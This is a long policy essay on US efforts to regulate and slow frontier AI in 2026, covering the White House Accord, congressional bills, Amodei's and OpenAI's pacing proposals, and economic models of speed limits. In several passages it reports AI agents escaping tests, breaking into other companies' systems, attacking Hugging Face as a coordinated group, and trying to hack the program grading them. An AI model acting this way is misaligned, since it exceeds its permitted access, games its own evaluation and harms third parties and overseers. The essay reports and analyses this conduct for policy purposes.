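An accelerationist can fairly describe the test escapes as failures of ordinary computer security, which companies found, disclosed and could fix. Matthew Barnett expects AI to become safer through this process. But making the tests more secure would leave unexplained why the models kept going once they had reached somebody else's computers. It also matters whether companies act on what they learn. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings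 months before the hacking began.

Members of Congress reacted quickly to the OpenAI incident. On 23 July a bipartisan group in the House proposed a "kill switch" bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). On the same day Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version of their FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers.

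Congress made very little progress after that. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing another kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators didn't expect any of them to advance. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked in his newsletter whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" and compared its inaction with its failure on social media.

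This fits the regulatory ratchet poorly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could tighten its rules soon after Three Mile Island because it already existed and had the power to refuse a licence. AI had no such agency, so the incidents produced bills instead of rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart include the lack of such an agency in what they call regulatory debt.

### The Accord

The White House's answer to the incidents was a one-page agreement. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name the president now prefers for AI. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

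1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
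4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The fourth layer addresses a real weakness, since warnings achieve little if executives can ignore them. But the committee belongs to a company that may lose money by delaying a product. Mascellino describes no right for regulators or the public to see the auditors' findings.

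Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Two weeks earlier, ARI (2026) and allied campaign groups had argued in a letter to the Senate that such promises weren't enough, because voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

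After 1979, American nuclear companies managed to police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but it worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. Like the utilities, the AI companies have a strong shared interest in avoiding a disaster, but no comparable agency backs their agreement.

The Accord may still become stricter in practice. By early December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The Accord has no penalty for missing that date, but after what happened in June, a company might not want to risk the government finding another way to punish it.

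### Three bills in Congress

In early December 2026 members of Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much else they would require:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
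|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards that the government sets |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
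| Limits on how fast AI improves | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal approvals into a formal licence. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having evaluators test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. The earlier test matters because the summer's escapes happened before any customer was involved. Developers would be liable if a model did unintended harm to someone outside the company. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. An open letter from AI company employees in July and a legislative outline by Amodei in November also asked for ways to control the pace of development.

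The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it on the first day of its new session in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. AI policy can change a lot in that time. In June 2025, 18 months before December 2026, the Senate was still debating whether to ban state AI laws.

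Some of that delay is hard to avoid. Someone has to write the standards, and the EU's experience suggests they would be late. The government would also have to compete with the companies that build frontier models to hire evaluators who understand them. But Congress could have the simplest duties, such as reporting incidents, take effect well before the rest. California's duties took effect three months after Newsom signed SB 53.

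The long gap could also recreate the problem of June, because for a year and a half officials would have the power to stop a model without finished standards for judging one. The sponsors promise due process, and Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the emergency power as meant for "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those limits would still improve on export controls, which Congress didn't design for this purpose.

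Democrats won back Congress in the November midterms and will take over in January. Their committee chairs will then be able to schedule hearings, issue subpoenas and bring these bills to the floor. Bills that haven't passed before the handover will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

But Trump remains president until January 2029. In June Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. The elections therefore made a serious debate much more likely, but a law only somewhat more likely.

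### How fast, and at what price

People often defend executive action because it is quick. The events since 2024 partly support them:

| Step | Counted from | Time taken | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 takes effect | Introduction of SB 1047 | 23 months | Yes |
| Executive order on early access | Announcement of Mythos | About 2 months | No |
| Anthropic withdraws two models | Executive order | 10 days | Yes |
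| Anthropic restores them | Withdrawal | 19 days | Restriction ended |
| White House Accord | OpenAI's July incident | About 10 weeks | No |

The administration acted within days only once, when an existing law gave it the power to forbid something. When it had to create something new, it took months and produced promises. The FDA also authorised COVID-19 vaccines quickly by using emergency powers that Congress had written years earlier. Anyone who wants a government to respond quickly to dangerous AI should therefore care a lot about which powers it already has.

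The export-control law was poorly suited to this job. It deals with foreigners' access to technology, so it offers no obvious way to restrict a model that is equally dangerous when Americans use it. It also exempts most decisions from the usual public notice requirements and ordinary court review, which makes them faster and harder for companies to challenge.

Moving quickly did cause the problems that critics feared. The administration finished the framework the June order called for but didn't publish it. In October, Conner listed basic questions that were still unanswered, including which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it. The Information reported in early November that officials were refusing to release information about it. Developers planning a launch can't follow rules they haven't seen, and this is likely to be hardest for small companies without contacts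 in Washington.

Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. This raises concerns about political motives because the first target was Anthropic, whose chief executive is the industry's best-known advocate of slower development and, according to Basu, a bogeyman to Trump's supporters. The government may have had excellent reasons to worry about Mythos, and it also asked OpenAI to limit a model, which counts against a purely political explanation. But outsiders can't check the government's reasons because the test is classified.

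Keeping the test itself secret is defensible. Developers can't train a model to pass questions they haven't seen, and publishing the questions might reveal to attackers which methods worry the government most. But that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it can take or how a company can appeal. The FDA protects companies' trade secrets while publishing its standards and deadlines.

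Moving fast did not require secrecy either. The interim rules for gene splicing and the FDA's conditions for COVID-19 vaccines both came quickly, and both were public. The four months between the June order and Conner's list of questions gave the administration enough time to publish at least the procedure.

The clearest limit in the arrangement is the 30-day cap on early access, but it applies only to models that developers submit voluntarily. It didn't apply to the export controls, which kept Fable from the public for 19 days and could have done so for much longer.

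## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

The White House Accord and most of the American bills deal with whether a particular model is safe. In the summer of 2026, people who work at AI companies began to ask for something broader that they call pacing, a way to limit the speed of frontier development without stopping it. They reason that AI should develop more slowly if governments can't act faster.

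### The July letter

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its main request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was for the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They wanted governments to be able to slow this process later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

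Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, signed the letter. In a discussion collected in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he says that he and most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

That makes sense given what they expect. Suppose AI now makes one year's worth of progress each year. Ball, expecting automated research to raise this to ten, might want to hold it at three. A critic who expects automation to raise it only to two would object to "slowing AI down", even though Ball's limit allows faster progress than the critic expects. Mowshowitz thinks most sincere disagreement about AI policy comes from different forecasts like these. If the critic's forecast is right, a limit of three would never slow progress, and its main drawback would be the inspectors and legal powers needed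 to enforce it.

Samuel Hammond argues that speed could be dangerous in itself. Human researchers used to need months to develop each new model, which gave everyone else time to test the previous one and repair the weaknesses it exposed. Automated research would remove that time, so Hammond wants companies to deliberately wait between models. He suggests an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust law. Without that protection, competitors who agreed to slow down might look like a cartel.

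Some people wanted to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause immediately, and quoted promises each company had made to stop if its models became too dangerous. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that it would be rational for a company to stop on its own. In August, Mowshowitz didn't think a full pause was warranted, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before. He also warned that an unprepared government would end up slowing AI "using whatever is handy at the time". The Commerce Department had already done roughly that in June, when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

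### How much faster AI research has become

The case for pacing depends on the claim that AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This is weak evidence, because an AI model can write a lot of code without making much progress.

The independent evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, produced a better estimate in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

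This is a serious change for slow institutions. At the doubled rate, AI would make as much progress on these tasks during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month lead time as it used to make in three years.

But METR studied only one company, and AI may be improving more slowly on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A doubling is also much less than the explosion Hammond describes, and the speed-up could level off if researchers run short of computing power. Outsiders can't examine the estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but it leaves the public with less evidence for a decision it is supposed to make, which is how fast is too fast.

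Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that a company could share: how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A government would need figures like these before it could enforce any limit on the pace of AI development.

### From disclosure to speed limits

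Dario Amodei of Anthropic changed his proposals several times as the models improved:

| Period | What Amodei wanted | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2025 | Companies disclose their safety procedures and report incidents | Nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules |
| June 2026 | Mandatory testing, and government power to block a release | Models had become a real threat to computer security |
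| September 2026 | Evaluators inside companies, and coordinated limits on speed | AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other systems |
| November 2026 | Laws that also cover training and internal use | A model can go wrong, or thieves can steal it, before release |

In his June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration for frontier models. It would cover only cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He thought AI might eventually need rules more like those for nuclear materials, but he didn't want to go further than the evidence supported.

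Three months later, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents worked as a group, and some sacrificed themselves for its success. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his guess, but it doesn't assume that the agents will become more hostile.

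Amodei thinks a pause in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, would have made little sense. The models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a plan, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

How much a slowdown would achieve depends on how companies use the time. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated in August that about 20 of more than 1,000 people at OpenAI were working on controlling self-improving AI. If that share stayed the same, an extra year would achieve little.

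Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns these ideas into an outline for legislation. Parekh describes its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company assesses a frontier model's risks when it starts training the model or using it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the model, and the government can block a release or a training run.
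3. Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
4. The company waits before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. An agency can block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

In September, Amodei also considered a limit on the computing power that companies could use for capability research. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike.

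As Parekh points out, the second and fifth parts together come close to requiring a licence to train. Amodei nevertheless calls the proposal "pacing". He rejects a general pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks developers can build it safely. But a company that couldn't meet the fifth condition would have to stop anyway.

### What a waiting period would do

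Anthropic has itself adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January, and moved over 100 more technical staff into safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day period could become longer.

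A wait like this would do little while new models are months apart, because researchers can keep working with the old one. It would matter much more if AI could build its own successor quickly. Hammond expected that automated research could soon produce a major improvement at least every 24 hours. If each generation had to wait before helping to build the next, the greatest number of generations in a year would be

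365 ÷ (days of waiting)

That is 26 for a 14-day wait, about six for 60 days and four for 90. The rule therefore imposes little burden unless self-improvement turns out to be fast, in which case it sets a firm limit.

The weak point is the phrase "much more capable". A company could make many small improvements, each too minor to trigger the wait, and use each one immediately. To prevent this, the law would have to base the trigger on the total improvement since the last wait.

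A slowdown also helps only if it slows safety research less than capability research, and badly designed paperwork could easily slow safety research more. Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. That is sensible, but much of this work overlaps with capability research. Better tools for running experiments, for example, help both, so somebody has to decide whether building them counts as safety work.

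### Limits based on predicting text

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. *Perplexity* measures how well it does this:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ]

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10, the same as if it gave equal probability to ten options each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

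Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November and suggested using the measure to set shared limits. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, according to Kaplan's (2026) summary in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

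Developers keep getting better results from the same amount of computing power. The EU's computing threshold misses those gains, while perplexity has one clear advantage in that it captures the ones that come from initial training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

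Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in return but argued against relying on them. Perplexity doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game a limit, and that a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could make things worse, because it rewards high scores, and Amodei's main worry is agents that will do almost anything to get them.

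Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among models with published weights, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast at a given perplexity as they did at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the frontier gained 20 points a year, models with no improvement in perplexity would gain about ten. A limit could therefore at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, because companies would move researchers and computing power into the later stages of training.

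The two companies' plans differ more in enforcement than in measurement. Amodei wants an agency that can stop a training run. Parekh notes that OpenAI's essay gives no role to government and mentions no waiting period or penalty, although the company disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

A limit can also be set in the wrong place. If people learn about AI mainly by building and using it, slowing down delays the knowledge they need. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem, in which people can learn by doing, which means scaling the technology up, or by waiting at the current scale. Scaling up is risky because it is irreversible, but waiting delays any benefits.

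Take a simple example. A larger AI system will bring society a gain of 10 a year if it's safe and a loss of 20 a year if it's dangerous, and there is a 70 per cent chance that it's safe. The company gets the whole gain but bears only a quarter of the loss. If everyone will know the truth after a year, the expected totals over two years are:

| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2 | 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 |
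| Wait a year, then build only if safe | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

The company builds now, although society would be better off if it waited. But suppose people can find out whether the system is safe only by building it. Then nobody learns anything by waiting a year, and building a year later is worth 1 to society instead of 2. The right speed depends on how people learn whether the system is safe, and the company usually knows more about that than the regulator does.

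Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would choose to scale the technology, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go further. Below that cap, the company can do what it likes without paying anything. The regulator adjusts the cap as new evidence comes in from use or the passage of time.

They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows it to have. If the company knows nothing extra, no rule can do better than the regulator's own choice of speed. If it does know more, it may choose to go slower than the cap. In the first version of the example, the company would want to wait a year only if the chance that the system is safe fell below 50 per cent, while society would want to wait at any chance below 80 per cent. So whenever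 the company slows down voluntarily, society would want it to, and the regulator loses nothing by allowing it.

A second theorem concerns regulators who change their minds. A company that expects this might rush or stall to influence the next rule. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule with the best worst-case result that a regulator would never have reason to replace midway. The results also hold if waiting gives people time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it.

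The theorems assume a regulator that wants what society wants, can see how far the technology has gone, and can enforce the cap perfectly. Drug regulation suggests that the first assumption is optimistic, because officials who get blamed mainly for accidents would set the cap too low. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. In the June version of their paper, a month before the OpenAI incident became public, they also said that the world might still be some distance from needing one.

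### Rivals who won't slow down

The model has only one company, but in reality a company that slows down may lose its lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra risk.

In the main scenario, the three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less. Gan also finds that the White House Accord wouldn't slow the race, because each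 company would still have as much to gain from speed as before.

The starting figures are hypothetical and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The common rule is also very severe. By Gan's formula, stretching 18 months to 69 would require each company to cut capability research from half of its computing power to less than 0.1 per cent, which is closer to a pause than to anything Amodei has proposed.

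Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, thinks people often exaggerate how hard it is to escape such a race. They treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's counterexample, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly.

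A country that expects its rival to race should race too. But suppose the rival holds back. Racing then gives the country a 50 per cent chance of a world it dominates, while waiting gives it a 90 per cent chance of a shared one. Waiting is better if

0.9 × (value of a shared world) > 0.5 × (value of a dominated world)

This holds whenever a shared world is worth more than about 56 per cent as much as a dominated one. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Both sides will go slowly if each trusts the other to, and no outside force has to punish cheating. This cooperation fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, which Carlsmith accepts could happen.

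Carlsmith still wants governments to "build the brakes", meaning the ability to slow AI if stronger evidence of danger appears. He worries that an international system for doing this would concentrate power over AI in very few hands, or give up ground to authoritarian states. He nevertheless objects to people who accept that survival might require a slowdown but oppose one anyway, saying that their plan in those scenarios is to die.

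People usually have China in mind when they say that rivals won't slow down. Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules to win a race makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, rules slow innovation a lot, and racing makes the country safer. He thinks all three are false. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for instance, fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

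That figure supports both sides' arguments. If leads disappear in months, moving a few months faster doesn't secure lasting dominance, but a delay of the same length could put a rival ahead. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If a 90-day wait stopped progress completely, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and the next model would require another wait. Abiri's claim that rules attract investment fits poorly with the studies of Europe's data protection law, which found fewer deals with young companies.

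His third point is much stronger. If the danger is that people lose control of AI, a country doesn't win by losing control first. A country can also slow down more safely if its rivals can't steal its models. Anthropic gave this as one reason for delaying its next training run. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China for the same purpose, alongside talks with the Chinese government on AI safety.

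Companies have tried to deal with rivals by writing exceptions into their own promises. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company set itself a speed limit, but lets it break the limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception has to require proof because most companies think they are more careful than their rivals, and if each one acts on that belief, none of them will slow down.

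### Who gains from the rules

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, and a company with thousands of staff can bear the cost more easily than a newcomer.

The plan exempts companies well behind the frontier, though, so a small start-up would face the rules only once it had nearly caught up. The plan's capability thresholds hurt the leader most, because it reaches them first and has to wait while others catch up. A waiting period after every new model hurts the leader less, since each company has to wait in turn and the order may not change. If Sacks is right about any part of the plan, it is more likely to be the waiting period.

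Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei probably means what he says, but objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can drop them when they get in its way. He wrote in September, when the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American had reported similar doubts in the summer, after an earlier warning from Anthropic came within days of its confidential filing to go public. In December, Parekh noted that the shares had risen about 8 per cent in early trading on news of Amodei's plan, so investors apparently didn't expect it to hurt the company much.

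Karpf is most persuasive about the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because governments send them and can impose large fines. An evaluator invited by the company can only report problems. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Entry-level jobs at Anthropic pay around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fraction of that will sooner or later apply for one. If the company pays evaluators as much as its own staff, they depend on the company. Karpf compares this with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

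The November outline deals with part of this by requiring evaluators by law and giving the government power to act on their findings, but it doesn't solve the problem of pay. A levy on AI companies could fund the evaluators' salaries through a public agency, much as drug companies' fees pay for reviewers at the FDA, although critics of the FDA worry about that arrangement too.

A proposal can be right even if it serves its author's interests. The employees who signed the July letter had less to gain, and Anthropic gave up some revenue by pausing the general release of new frontier models. But Karpf's objection is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details.

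### Whether anyone can slow AI at all

The researcher Katja Grace's *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) lists many technologies that people have slowed or stopped, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. She was replying to people who think it is pointless to discuss slowing AI because nobody can hold back such a useful technology. Her examples also include vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around 500,000 people a year. American rules blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

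By Grace's argument, people are so used to the pace of medicine that they rarely think of it as a technology governments have slowed. It would also be odd if money could speed up a technology but rules and costs could never slow it down.

Grace's examples show that slowing a technology is possible, but in many of them it was done badly. Blocking a vaccine for a generation, as happened in one case, is exactly what accelerationists fear. AI may also be harder to slow than anything on the list. Scientists don't agree on how likely a catastrophe is, a slowdown would cost a great deal of money, and several countries would have to agree on it quickly. It's hard to find an earlier case that combined all three difficulties.

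The first of these obstacles shrank in 2026, when real incidents made the danger easier to explain. The second is smaller than it sounds, because nobody in the pacing debate wants to take away the models people already use. International agreement is still the hardest part. But as Carlsmith points out, AI development needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, so governments know where to apply pressure. Gene editing in plants has no comparable pressure point.

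### How to keep a limit temporary

Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. The obvious remedy is to have the moratorium expire unless lawmakers renew it.

Laws with expiry dates do not always expire. Congress let its ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004. But after the attacks of September 2001, it gave the government 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire in 2005, then made 14 permanent. It also made a temporary ban on internet access taxes permanent.

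Whether an expiring law is renewed seems to depend on who wants renewal and how well organised they are. Gun owners opposed renewal in the first case, while security agencies and internet companies supported it in the other two. AI companies are rich and well organised, and most would gain if a speed limit ended, so an expiry date is more likely to end the limit too early than to let it last forever. A deadlocked Congress could let it expire without anyone deciding that AI had become safe.

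The other remedy is to tie the limit to evidence. Under OpenAI's plan and the fifth part of Amodei's, a company can go further once its safeguards have improved enough. This is closer to the adaptive limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, and to the Asilomar scientists' plan to revise their rules "upward or downward". Tying the limit to evidence works only if someone defines "enough" beforehand. The rule that kept radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" had no such definition, and nuclear plants went on reducing doses long after it was worth the money. Nobody can yet state an AI model's reliability as a number, so an agency could keep asking for more tests indefinitely.

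The definitions also have to be easy to change. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend putting them in regulations that an agency can update, because a definition in a statute may be obsolete before the legislature revises it.

An expiry date and a test can make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a limit lasts for a year, and a company can escape it sooner by passing a published test. If the test turns out to be impossible, lawmakers still have to revisit the rule when the year ends. If the companies lobby against renewal, their failure to pass the test gives lawmakers a reason to resist. Congress could also let the agency extend the limit once, for a few months, so that it wouldn't lapse merely because lawmakers were busy.
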